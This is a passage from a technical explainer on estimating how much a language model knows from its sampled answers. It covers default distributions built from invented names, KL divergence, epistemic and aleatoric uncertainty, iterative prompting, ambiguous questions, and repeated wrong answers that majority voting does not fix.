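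Together, these results largely contradict the claim that nothing constrains the answers to an unfamiliar question. The answers may scatter, but they may also form a smooth peak, repeat one round number or consist of repeated refusals. A model can produce a smooth peak without knowing about the particular case if the plausible answers already lie close together. Suppose a model is asked repeatedly for the height of an invented male footballer, and its answers have a mean of 182 cm and a standard deviation of 6 cm. Half the answers then lie within about 4 cm, or 2%, of the median, which easily meets the working limit for a smooth peak.

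### Comparing answers with the default distribution

A better test is to ask whether a model's answers about a particular case differ from the ones it gives when it knows nothing about the case. The default distribution is the set of answers it gives to that type of question in the absence of specific knowledge, and invented cases provide a way to estimate it:

1. Make up at least 30 names that resemble the real one in style, language and country, and check that none of them exists.
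2. Ask about each with the same prompt and settings as the real question, with web search switched off, and draw the same number of samples.
3. Pool the answers, keeping refusals as a class of their own.
4. Measure how much the answers to the real question diverge from the pool.

Jung and Gonen provide some support for using invented cases in this way. Across 64 combinations of model, prompt type and dataset, a model's abstention rate on invented entities correlated at 0.755 with its rate on rare real ones, but at only 0.322 with its rate on common ones. Human raters found the invented entities less specific than the rare real ones, however, so the names need to be chosen carefully. Web search also has to be off. Jung and Gonen note that a chatbot that searches for an invented name probably abstains because it finds nothing. This would hide the model's own default.

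The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for answers *k* with probabilities *Pₖ* in the real case and *Qₖ* in the default is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. When both follow a normal distribution, with means μ and standard deviations σ, it becomes

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \ln\frac{\sigma_Q}{\sigma_P} + \frac{\sigma_P^2 + (\mu_P - \mu_Q)^2}{2\sigma_Q^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

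Town populations fit this formula better as base-10 logarithms, so that 4 stands for 10,000 people and 5 for 100,000. As a made-up example, suppose a model's answers about invented towns have a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The default is then a smooth hump centred on 10,000, with about two-thirds of the answers between 2,500 and 40,000. The middle half of the answers spans a factor of about 6.4, so the default is neither peaked nor chaotic by the working limits for shape.

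A half-known town has answers with a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which puts most of them between 32,000 and 50,000. Its divergence from the default is

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.1} + \frac{0.1^2 + 0.6^2}{2 \times 0.6^2} - \frac{1}{2} = 1.79 + 0.51 - 0.50 \approx 1.81 \text{ nats}$$

| Case | Mean | Standard deviation | Divergence from the default (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-known town | 4.6 | 0.1 | 1.81 |
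| Another invented town | 4.05 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Town known to have about 10,000 people | 4.0 | 0.1 | 1.31 |
| Town known only to be ordinary | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

A divergence of 1.81 nats means that answers about the half-known town are, on a geometric average, about six times as probable under that town's own distribution as under the default. For the invented town, the ratio is 1.01. The distribution for the town known to have about 10,000 people has the same mean as the default, but it also differs clearly from the default because it is much narrower.

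The last row shows a kind of knowledge that the comparison misses. Suppose a model has learned only that a real town is small and ordinary. This is true and relevant, but the model's default answers already fit an ordinary town, so they barely change, and the comparison cannot distinguish this town from an invented one. This may not matter much in practice, since the estimate is no more precise than a guess about a town picked at random.

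Small samples inflate the divergence. Even if the answers come from the default, their sample mean and standard deviation will differ from the default's by chance, and any difference increases the estimate. With normally distributed answers, the average estimate is about 0.24 nats from five draws, 0.05 from 20 and 0.02 from 50, although the true value is zero. With 50 draws, about one estimate in 20 will exceed 0.06 by chance. Using a histogram inflates the estimate more, by about 0.09 on average with ten bins and 50 draws, and the divergence is infinite if an answer falls in a bin that is empty in the default.

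An invented town's answers may differ from the pool because of how its name sounds, as well as through sampling error. A model might answer about 5,000 for one invented name and 20,000 for another, with little spread around either. Answers whose base-10 logarithms have a mean of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2 diverge from the pooled default by 0.78 nats, even though the model knows nothing about the town. It is therefore safest to leave some invented towns out of the pool, measure the divergence of each, and treat a real town as partly known only if its divergence exceeds nearly all of theirs.

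A large divergence from this default suggests a usable estimate only if the answers are also narrower than the default, and even then they may still be far from the truth. For example, the logarithms of the scattered answers for Corrisby have a mean of 4.66 and a standard deviation of 1.01. They diverge from the default by 1.00 nat, but they are less precise than a default guess.

When a model refuses by default, its decision to answer is informative. If it refuses in 90% of draws about invented towns and in 10% of draws about a real one, the KL divergence between the refusal rates alone is 1.76 nats. The real town's name must affect the model somehow, even if the model's numerical answers about the town look no different from guesses.

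### Why a high likelihood does not show familiarity

Checking the probability a model gives to an input is simpler than sampling answers, but it doesn't always show that the input is unfamiliar. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found cases where image-generating models gave high probability to images unlike their training data, although a model that has learned the distribution of that data would seem likely to give such images low probability.

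A generative model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The new CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.464 bits per dimension and the SVHN photographs 2.389, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the average gap was about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of generative model also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers, and averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference.

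The explanation is mostly statistical. House-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they lie closer to the centre of the distribution that the model learned. For example, suppose a model learns a one-dimensional normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average log-likelihood of data with a mean of 0 and a variance of *v* is a constant minus *v*/2. The subtracted term is 0.5 for the training data but only 0.125 for an unrelated dataset with the same mean and a variance of 0.25, so the unrelated data have a higher average log-likelihood.

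As this predicts, making images greyer, which reduces their variation, raised their likelihood. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The effect also ran in only one direction, since a model trained on the house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the CIFAR-10 photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that likelihood alone cannot identify inputs that resemble the training data.

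Likelihood is more useful for names in text. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), the rank correlation between a name's average token log-probability and the number of views of its Wikipedia page averaged 0.70 across 22 language models. A name's likelihood is therefore a reasonable sign of familiarity, but a whole question can have a high probability because most of its words are common, even if the one name that matters is new to the model.

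A familiar name also does not make a statement true. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the probabilities that eight models gave to the place names in statements about the locations of cities. Invented names averaged about 0.02 and real ones between 0.14 and 0.25, but the measure did not separate true statements from false ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the averages were 0.248 for true statements and 0.240 for false ones, and for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the average was higher for false statements.

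## Wide spread with other causes: ambiguity, several right answers and chance

A model can know a subject well and still give scattered answers about it. Asked for the population of Georgia, it may give the country's figure in some samples and the US state's in others. Asked to roll a fair die, it may give a different number each time. Comparing the answers with the default distribution doesn't show whether the model knows the subject in such cases, because two clusters far from the default could be correct figures for two places or different guesses about one.

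### One distribution, two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty have exact definitions once there is a true distribution to compare the model with. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, write *p*\* for the true distribution of answers and *p* for the model's answer distribution. They take the cross-entropy between the two, which is the model's average loss on the question, as the total uncertainty and split it into two parts:

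$$-\sum_k p^*_k \ln p_k = H(p^*) + D(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy *H*(*p*\*) is the aleatoric part, which depends only on the question, and the KL divergence *D*(*p*\* ‖ *p*) is the epistemic part.

Suppose one model knows that a coin is fair, and another knows only that a coin has either two heads or two tails. If both models give answers in proportion to their beliefs, both call heads half the time. Say the second coin in fact has two heads. The total is then the same for both models, but it consists of opposite things:

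| Coin | True chance of heads | Model's share of heads | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) | Total (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Two-headed | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Someone who sees only the answers finds about 50% heads in both cases, however many draws they take.

Tomov and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any answer distribution over *K* answers, epistemic uncertainty is zero if the true distribution is the same, but −ln *p*_min, which is at least ln *K*, if the only right answer is the one to which the model gives the lowest probability, *p*_min. The same samples fit both cases, so no formula that uses only the answer distribution, such as semantic entropy or the top-answer share, can measure epistemic uncertainty without some further fact about the question.

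The missing fact is often that the question has exactly one right answer. Aleatoric uncertainty is then zero, and epistemic uncertainty is −ln *p* of the right answer. If the most common answer has a share of 0.3, the right answer has at most that share, so epistemic uncertainty is at least −ln 0.3, or 1.20 nats. Low entropy doesn't guarantee low epistemic uncertainty, because the model could be confident and wrong, but a model with a low average loss can't be confidently wrong very often. This is why measures of spread can do well on trivia questions, which mostly have one answer.

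Whether we call uncertainty epistemic or aleatoric also depends on what information we count as obtainable. A die that has landed under a cup has a definite result, so the uncertainty is epistemic for anyone who can lift the cup. For anyone who can't, it is aleatoric for practical purposes.

Ambiguity is an awkward case. More facts about either Georgia would not tell a model which one the user meant, but a word from the user would. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, therefore treat doubt about the meaning of a question separately, under the name denotational uncertainty. For a question *q* with possible readings *d*, the probability of an answer *a* is

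$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(d \mid q)\, P(a \mid d)$$

The first factor is the model's uncertainty about what the user means, and the second is its uncertainty about the answer once the meaning is fixed. Tomov and colleagues instead treat any case of several valid answers as aleatoric uncertainty, even if a clearer question would have had only one.

### What a second toss adds

Two tosses of the same coin can distinguish cases that one toss cannot. A fair coin lands heads twice with probability 0.25. A coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails does so with probability 0.50, because the second toss always repeats the first.

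Two answers from separate sessions can't distinguish the two models. The second model's choice of coin in one session is independent of its choice in the other, so both models call heads twice only 25% of the time. To tell them apart, each model has to be shown the first result before it predicts the second. The fair-coin model will then still give heads 50%, while the other will move to 100% or 0%.

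Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model on questions that each come with two answers drawn independently from the real source, such as labels from two different people. The model learns to predict the first answer from the question alone, and the second from the question and the first answer together. They compare this to a student peeking at someone else's paper, which wouldn't help an expert. So if seeing the first answer improves a well-trained model's prediction of the second, the model lacked some knowledge relevant to the question.

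After training, the method needs no more real answers. To check a reply *y*, the software scores it once as a first answer, *p*₁(*y*), and once as a second answer when the first was also *y*, *p*₂(*y* | *y*). Two formulas combine the scores:

$$V(y) = p_1(y)\,\big[p_2(y \mid y) - p_1(y)\big] \qquad\qquad C(y) = \frac{p_1(y)}{p_2(y \mid y)}$$

*V* estimates the squared error in the model's probability, and *C* is a confidence score. For the fair coin, the model gives heads a probability of 0.5 both times, so *V* is 0 and *C* is 1. For the other coin, it gives heads 0.5 and then 1, so *V* is 0.25 and *C* is 0.5. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, the gap between the model's 50% and the coin's true chance of heads, whether that is 0 or 100%.

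The guarantee requires the model to be calibrated on pairs. Among all the questions it treats alike, each pair of answers has to occur as often as the model predicts. If so, Johnson and colleagues prove that *V* equals the average squared gap between the model's probability and the true one, and that for any β between 0 and 1,

$$P\left(|\text{gap}| \ge \sqrt{V/\beta}\right) \le \beta$$

For example, among all the coins to which the model gives a 50% chance of heads with *V* no higher than 0.0005, at least 95% must have a true chance of heads between 40% and 60%. The fraction of replies that the real source would never give is at most one minus the average confidence score *C*. Both guarantees hold on average over many questions, not for each one. For yes-or-no answers, Johnson and colleagues also prove a version that works with a badly calibrated model if there is a separate set of questions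 with two real answers each.

A test of the method on text used a small language model trained from scratch to make true statements about the digits of π. The statements varied in style and content, so any one of them had a low probability even when the model knew the digit. Early digits came up more often in training than late ones, and the model had not learned the 2,506th. Its statement that this digit is spelled S-E-V-E-N had a confidence of 0.094, and "That's an even number" had 0.53. These are close to the chances that each statement is true of a random digit, which are one in ten and one in two. But "Sure, that's six" got 0.25, which is too high for a pure guess.

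Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was generally slightly below the theoretical limit. Filtering by *C* let through more replies with fewer errors than filtering by probability or by the size of clusters of equivalent samples. But some replies had a *C* above 1, which would be impossible if the model were perfectly calibrated, and a few malformed ones reached 10,000 or more. Johnson and colleagues therefore suggest rejecting replies whose *C* is far from 1 in either direction.

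The clearest comparison with older methods used small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The test was whether a method could predict the network's own error, since some pictures are hard for people and others are hard only for the network. The better of two networks trained on pairs predicted a squared error, summed over the possible labels, of 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. A standard alternative, which measures how much eight separately trained networks disagree, predicted 0.014 against an actual error of 0.053. A harder version of the task added classes and scrambled the middle of each picture, which raised the actual errors to about 0.15 for both methods. The pair-trained network's estimate rose to 0.153, but the eight networks' estimate stayed at 0.014 because they all failed in much the same way.

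In a third test, a model imitated experts crossing a frozen lake. The experts always knew which patch was unsafe, but the model was shown it only half the time. Plain imitation would have sent the model across the ice at random when the patch was hidden. With *C* required to be within 0.05 of 1, the model crossed when the patch was visible and otherwise went round the lake.

All these results come from models trained on pairs. Someone using a commercial chatbot can't retrain it, and many datasets have only one answer per question. Johnson and colleagues hope that developers will collect pairs for fine-tuning, which takes far less data than pretraining, but they tested the idea only on small models.

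### Putting earlier answers into the prompt

An ordinary language model can also read an earlier answer if the prompt includes it. Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, use this to look for epistemic uncertainty without any special training:

1. Ask the question and record the answer, *Y*₁.
2. Ask again with a prompt that repeats the question, states that one answer to it is *Y*₁, and requests an answer.
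3. Record the new answer, *Y*₂. The prompt can then include both answers and request a third, and so on.
4. Repeat the whole sequence several times and measure how strongly later answers depend on earlier ones.

Their preliminary experiments show why this might work. They repeated a wrong or alternative answer in the prompt and tracked the probabilities of that answer and the original one, scaled to add up to one. For the capital of the UK, London's probability started at almost 1 and was still about 0.96 after 100 repetitions of Paris. For Ireland's national instrument, the harp started at 0.936 and the uilleann pipes at 0.063, but repeating the pipes quickly drove the harp's probability to near zero.

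The request "Name a city in the UK" provides the best contrast. London started at 0.958 and Manchester at 0.041, much the same split as for the harp and the pipes, but repeating Manchester left London with a fairly large share. Ordinary sampling would have shown nearly identical distributions for a fact the model was unsure of and a question with many right answers.

Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified attention head, the part of a language model that sets how much weight each piece of the prompt gets. A question that appeared often in training gets a large weight, so the output follows what the model learned. If the question was rare, its weight is small and the head copies the answer repeated in the prompt. With enough repetitions, this can happen even when the question is familiar.

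The lower bound on epistemic uncertainty follows from one assumption, that the right distribution of answers is the same whatever earlier answers appear in the prompt. Let *Q*(*y*₁, *y*₂) be the model's probability of answering *y*₁ and then *y*₂, and let *P* be the true distribution. By the assumption, the true probability of the pair is *P*(*y*₁)*P*(*y*₂). Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the divergence of the model's pairs from the true pairs (the opposite direction from the divergence that Tomov and colleagues use). With *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ for the model's distributions of first and second answers, it splits into three terms:

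$$D(Q \,\|\, P \times P) = I(Q) + D(Q_1 \,\|\, P) + D(Q_2 \,\|\, P) \;\ge\; I(Q)$$

The first term is the mutual information between the two answers:

$$I(Q) = \sum_{y_1, y_2} Q(y_1, y_2) \ln \frac{Q(y_1, y_2)}{Q_1(y_1)\,Q_2(y_2)}$$

The other two terms depend on the unknown truth, but neither can be negative, so dropping them leaves a lower bound that can be computed from the model alone. Suppose a model gives a town's population as 12,000 or 15,000, each half the time. If including either figure in the prompt raises that figure's probability to 0.9, the mutual information between the first and second answers is 0.37 nats. If the second answer doesn't depend on the first, the mutual information is zero.

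A high mutual information is therefore a warning, but a model can have a mutual information of zero and still be wrong if it gives the same wrong answer whatever the prompt contains.

The assumption can also fail in ordinary use. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues exclude questions whose answers build on one another, such as successive steps of an algorithm. The assumption would fail less obviously if an earlier answer prompted a model to give a different one. Suppose a model asked for a princess in the film *Frozen* always followed Elsa with Anna and Anna with Elsa. Its mutual information would be 0.69 nats, as high as if it always copied the earlier answer. The method would then flag the model as lacking knowledge even though both answers are right.

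In their main tests, they used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, drew ten samples per question and limited the sequence to two answers. The estimate weights each sample by its probability, so it needs token probabilities. Anyone without them would have to count how often each pair of answers occurs, which takes many more draws because chance coincidences in a small sample look like dependence.

On 50,000 questions from TriviaQA and 12,038 from AmbigQA, mutual information did about as well as semantic entropy at deciding which questions to leave unanswered. Both did better than using the probability of the model's top answer or asking the model to check itself. Most of these questions either have one answer or had one that the model strongly favoured, so aleatoric uncertainty added little to semantic entropy.

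The researchers then added requests with many right answers, such as naming a type of some object. They kept only the 842 requests where the entropy of the model's answers exceeded 0.7 nats, and mixed them with 842 questions from each of the other sets. With one threshold for the whole mixture, semantic entropy rejected nearly every question with widely spread answers, while mutual information accepted many of them with few errors. The mixture suits mutual information rather well, though, because the model was almost never wrong on the added requests. Mutual information could therefore do well by accepting that whole class of requests, without detecting the errors within it.

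### Two studies of ambiguous questions

Cole and colleagues studied ambiguity with PaLM, a large Google model from 2022. They drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 and compared four ways of deciding when the model should abstain. Repetition is the fraction of samples that match the model's answer at temperature 0. Diversity is one minus the ratio of distinct answers to samples. Likelihood is the probability of the answer string. The fourth method, asking the model whether its answer was true, did worst on unambiguous questions, so they didn't test it on ambiguous ones.

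The questions were real Google searches, which human raters divided into clear and ambiguous ones. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from PaLM and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM.

| Model and questions | Likelihood | Diversity | Repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM, unambiguous | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| PaLM, ambiguous | 0.731 | 0.767 | 0.821 |
| Flan-PaLM, unambiguous | 0.833 | 0.807 | 0.797 |
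| Flan-PaLM, ambiguous | 0.698 | 0.718 | 0.794 |

Ambiguity lowered the AUROC of likelihood by more than 0.1 for both PaLM and Flan-PaLM, but it barely affected that of repetition. When Flan-PaLM had to be right on 80% of the ambiguous questions it answered, it could answer 52.9% of all the ambiguous questions using repetition, but only 27.3% using likelihood. Repetition also performed best on two further sets of questions that lacked a date or a place. With only five samples, it gave PaLM an AUROC of 0.801 on the ambiguous questions.

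The samples were much worse at showing whether a question was ambiguous. The best method was right 58% of the time on a set in which 53% of the questions were ambiguous, so always guessing "ambiguous" would have done nearly as well. Cole and colleagues suspect that almost every question is ambiguous to some degree. For example, someone who asks "Where is the world cup going to be?" usually wants to know the country, but a fan in the host country may want to know the cities.

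Tomov and colleagues reached a much more negative result two years later. To measure epistemic uncertainty directly, they needed a true distribution for each question, which they estimated by counting how often English Wikipedia states each valid answer. For a question asking for one princess in *Frozen*, they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, giving estimated probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They did this for 468 questions from a collection called MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and marked the new versions with an asterisk. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

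The six models tested were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The score is the probability that a measure ranks two questions in the right order of epistemic uncertainty, and random ranking would score 0.5. The ranges cover all six models, except for the ensemble, which combined three models at a time.

| Measure | TriviaQA, one right answer | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
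| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe of the internal state | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small network reading the internal state | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

A probe is a small model trained, in this case, to estimate a language model's epistemic uncertainty from its internal activations. The proof about answer distributions doesn't cover probes, which could in principle pick up information that the answers don't contain. Their performance fell less than that of the other measures on MAQA\*, but it started lower and ended not far above chance.

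Disagreement among models is an unreliable sign of error for a reason similar to the coin's. Suppose three models each give a different answer with complete certainty. If only one answer is right, at least two models are wrong. If all three are equally right, the average of the models is exactly the true distribution, although the measured disagreement is the same as in the first case.

Iterative prompting was the only method in the comparison designed for questions with several answers, and it did no better than semantic entropy. Tomov and colleagues doubt its premise that a wrong answer in the prompt has little effect on a model that has learned the right one, and they cite a growing literature showing that models can be swayed in such cases. This result is compatible with the earlier success with Gemini, because recognising a block of easy requests with many answers is a different task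 from ranking such questions by the model's knowledge of them.

Cole and colleagues and Tomov and colleagues both used questions from AmbigQA, and their results differ mostly because they scored different things. Cole and colleagues counted an answer as right if it fitted any reading of the question, whereas Tomov and colleagues measured how far the model's whole distribution of answers was from a reference distribution. A model that names Elsa in 98% of draws and Anna in 2% is always right by the first standard, but its epistemic uncertainty by the second is 0.67 nats, compared with 0.06 for a model that splits its answers evenly. Someone who needs only one correct answer can rely on either model, and agreement among samples remains a good guide for that purpose.

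The second standard also makes the debatable assumption that an ideal model would name each valid answer as often as Wikipedia does. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that models would approach that distribution, even with unlimited data. When they randomly altered the true distributions as a check, the results for the measures based on the model's answers held. They describe the scores as close to random, which is fair for MAQA\* but a little harsh for AmbigQA\*, where semantic entropy reached 0.66 and 0.67 with two of the base models.

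### One token that decides the answer

Some spread arises while the model is writing its reply. A model asked for the British head of state might begin by stating the year. It will then probably name Queen Elizabeth if it sampled 2021 and King Charles if it sampled 2024.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such forks in replies from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. They generated one reply by always taking the most likely token. At each position, they substituted every alternative token that had a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and sampled 30 new endings for each. They then tracked how the distribution of final answers changed along the reply and used a statistical test to find sudden jumps.

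One question was about an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common final answer until the 34th token, where the reply named Mia Sara, who was born on that day in 1967. After that, nearly every continuation gave Mia Sara as the answer. Confidence was about 40% when measured from the start of the reply and about 100% when measured from its last token. In a physics problem, the outcome depended on a single digit. The digit "9" had a probability of 54% and led to 9.8 metres per second squared, while "8" had a probability of 29% and led to 8.9.

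Other forks occurred at tokens with no obvious connection to the answer. In one arithmetic problem, opening a bracket at one point changed the most likely result from $504 to $3,528, and both were wrong.

Forks were more common in some tasks than in others. The test found at least one in 63% of replies to a task that involved joining the last letters of four names, 43% of replies to exam questions, 32% of replies to questions that combine several facts, and 27% of replies to school arithmetic. It found none in replies to a simple puzzle about coin flips. Each question required about a million tokens, so these figures come from about 30 questions per task and one model, which is now old.

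Forks don't bias counts taken from separate complete replies, but a fork can produce two tight clusters that look just like those for Georgia. Reading a few replies from each cluster often shows the difference. If the clusters differ on a fact, such as the actress's year of birth, the model lacks that fact and the spread is epistemic. If they rest on different readings of the question, the spread comes from the question's ambiguity.

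### Checks before blaming ignorance

The first check is to rewrite the question so that it has only one reading, and sample again. "What was the population of the country of Georgia in 2024?" leaves little room for a second cluster. Dates matter as much as names, since even "Who won more games between the Packers and the Bears?" has an answer that changes over time. The entropy of the original answers divides into a part due to the readings and a part that remains within them:

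$$H(A) = \Big[H(A) - \sum_d P(d)\,H(A \mid d)\Big] + \sum_d P(d)\,H(A \mid d)$$

Suppose the vague question has two equally common readings and its answers have an entropy of 0.99 nats. If the answers to each rewritten question have an entropy of 0.30 nats, ambiguity accounted for 0.69 nats of the original spread, and something else accounts for the remaining 0.30.

Cole and colleagues had the model rewrite the questions itself. Three of the six worked examples in their prompts for ambiguous questions restated the question before answering it. For example, a question about where "the new fallout game" takes place became one about *Fallout 76*, with the answer Appalachia. A user who knows which Georgia is meant can restate the question more reliably than a model can, because the samples revealed ambiguity so poorly.

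Another check is to reword the question without changing its meaning and draw the same number of answers for each version. A model that knows the right answers to a clear question should still give them when the wording changes, so a large shift in each answer's share suggests that the model has no firm basis for choosing between them. Such a shift doesn't prove ignorance, however. GPT-4o nearly always gave the correct height of Mount Bartle Frere, but an irrelevant sentence about a bank balance was enough to mislead it.

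Asking for all valid answers, with the conditions under which each holds, can distinguish several right answers from several guesses. If nearly every reply lists both Georgias with the same two figures, the earlier spread came from the question's ambiguity rather than from guessing. A list that changes from draw to draw is probably made up. Since one reply can now contain several answers, the shares no longer add up to one, and it is better to count how often each item appears across the lists. For a die or a coin, the equivalent is to ask for the probability of each outcome instead of a single result. The request also helps to identify guesses when a question has only one right answer. A model that offers three populations for one small town is guessing, unless it gives a different year or boundary for each.

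## Narrow spread without knowledge: repeated errors and the effects of post-training

A model can give the same answer fifty times with no sound basis for it. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) study what they call self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that a model repeats across random samples. Measures of spread can't detect these errors because the samples don't differ.

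### Ten samples and ten witnesses

If ten witnesses to a road accident all say the car was red without having spoken to each other, they are probably right, because ten people are very unlikely to make the same mistake separately. Agreement among ten samples from a language model is weaker evidence. The draws don't influence each other, but they all come from the same weights, so a falsehood learned in training can appear in every one.

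A made-up example shows how much this matters. Take questions with two possible answers, each equally likely to be right, and witnesses who are right 75% of the time. A model is also right 75% of the time, but for mixed reasons. It always answers 60% of the questions correctly, always gets 10% wrong because it learned a falsehood, and guesses on the other 30%. If *n* answers all agree, the chance that they are right is

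$$\text{witnesses: } \frac{0.75^n}{0.75^n + 0.25^n} \qquad\qquad \text{model: } \frac{0.6 + 0.3/2^n}{0.7 + 0.6/2^n}$$

| Answers that all agree | Right, if from separate witnesses | Right, if from one model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 79% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 85% |
| 10 | 99.998% | 86% |
| 50 | Practically 100% | 86% |

The first few samples are useful because they expose the guesses. After ten, hardly any guesses remain among the unanimous answers, but one unanimous answer in seven is still wrong, and more samples won't change that. In practice, the proportion depends on the model and the questions. In the tests by Arana and colleagues, 9.5% of answers were wrong when all five samples agreed.

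### Where wrong answers pile up

Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined the distribution of wrong answers. He picked nine questions at random from NeoSQuAD, a reading test that gives a passage and three possible answers with each question, and removed the passages. He then asked GPT-4o each question 1,200 times, with the answers in random order. On three of the nine questions, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

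Without the passage, the model may have had very little to go on, so we might have expected its choices to vary. Bradley then removed the question too and asked the model to choose from the list of answers alone. On one of the three problems, it still confidently chose the same answer, so that preference evidently had little to do with the question. On another, it switched answers.

Wrong answers in free text can recur because of associations in the training data. *Popular but Wrong* reports that many of ChatGPT's wrong answers name something better known than the right answer, and that 20% to 40% of them name something that occurs alongside the subject of the question more often than the right answer does. Such an association would bias every draw toward the same wrong answer.

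A model's wrong answers to a mathematics problem can be heavily concentrated on one answer. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) drew 200 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH, a standard collection, and did the same for AIME, an American school competition. On the MATH problems where a model's most frequent answer was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. On AIME the range was 20% to 63%. Errors in general are probably less concentrated, because these figures leave out every problem on which the wrong answers were too scattered for any one of them to outnumber the right answer.

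### Taking a vote

If errors were independent, a majority vote would remove most of them. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested this on questions with two possible answers, using five instruction-tuned open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. They took 25 samples per question at each of two temperatures. The table gives results at a temperature of 1 for BoolQ, a set of factual questions, and for the yes-or-no questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

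| Model | BoolQ: single answer | BoolQ: majority of 25 | Last Exam: single answer | Last Exam: majority of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 27.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 28.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 21.4% | 20.2% |

Voting makes a model's most common answer even more common. If a model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time, a majority of 25 samples is right about 85% of the time. At 40%, the majority is right only about 15% of the time. Gains on some questions can therefore cancel losses on others.

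The test was too small to rule out modest gains. It used only 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 100 from BoolQ, where the accuracy of a majority vote is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. Scores on the exam were far below the 50% expected from coin flips, partly because its makers had removed questions that leading models could already answer. But voting also failed to beat chance on 100 questions that had not been screened this way, about events after the models' training data ended. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 made little difference, changing the most frequent answer in only 2.9% of question-model pairs.

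Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried a rule that picks the "surprisingly popular" answer. Each respondent votes and predicts how others will vote, and the rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than predicted. In the standard example, 80% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average they predict that 92% will say so. The rule therefore chooses "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. The rule works when a minority knows the truth and expects the majority to be wrong, but the models' answers rarely had that structure. On Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the rule's choice was right 80% of the time, and on the other sets it was right about as often as chance.

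The models' stated confidence didn't help either, because it tracked agreement nearly as well as accuracy. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a plain-language summary of similar experiments, suggests that agreement might still serve as a warning that a question needs checking. That would require some other sign that the question is hard, since models also agree on most easy questions.

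### Five classes of knowledge

*KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies a model's knowledge of a question by its leading answers, meaning those that share the highest probability.

| Class | Leading answers | Right answer among them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent correct | One | Yes |
| Conflicting correct | More than one, but not all | Yes |
| Absent | All possible answers, equally | Yes, but only by default |
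| Conflicting wrong | More than one, but not all | No |
| Consistent wrong | One | No |

Entropy doesn't separate these classes. It is 1.37 bits both when two answers are equally likely and a third is rare (probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10) and when one answer is clearly the most likely (0.6, 0.2 and 0.2).

To classify a question, Xiao and colleagues write 20 paraphrases of it and collect 100 replies in total at a temperature of 1, each with a chain of reasoning. They then apply four statistical tests in order:

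1. If significantly more than half the replies are refusals or otherwise invalid, knowledge is absent.
2. If the valid answers don't differ significantly from an even spread, knowledge is also absent.
3. Otherwise, drop the least likely answers until two candidates remain, or stop earlier if more than two are tied for the lead.
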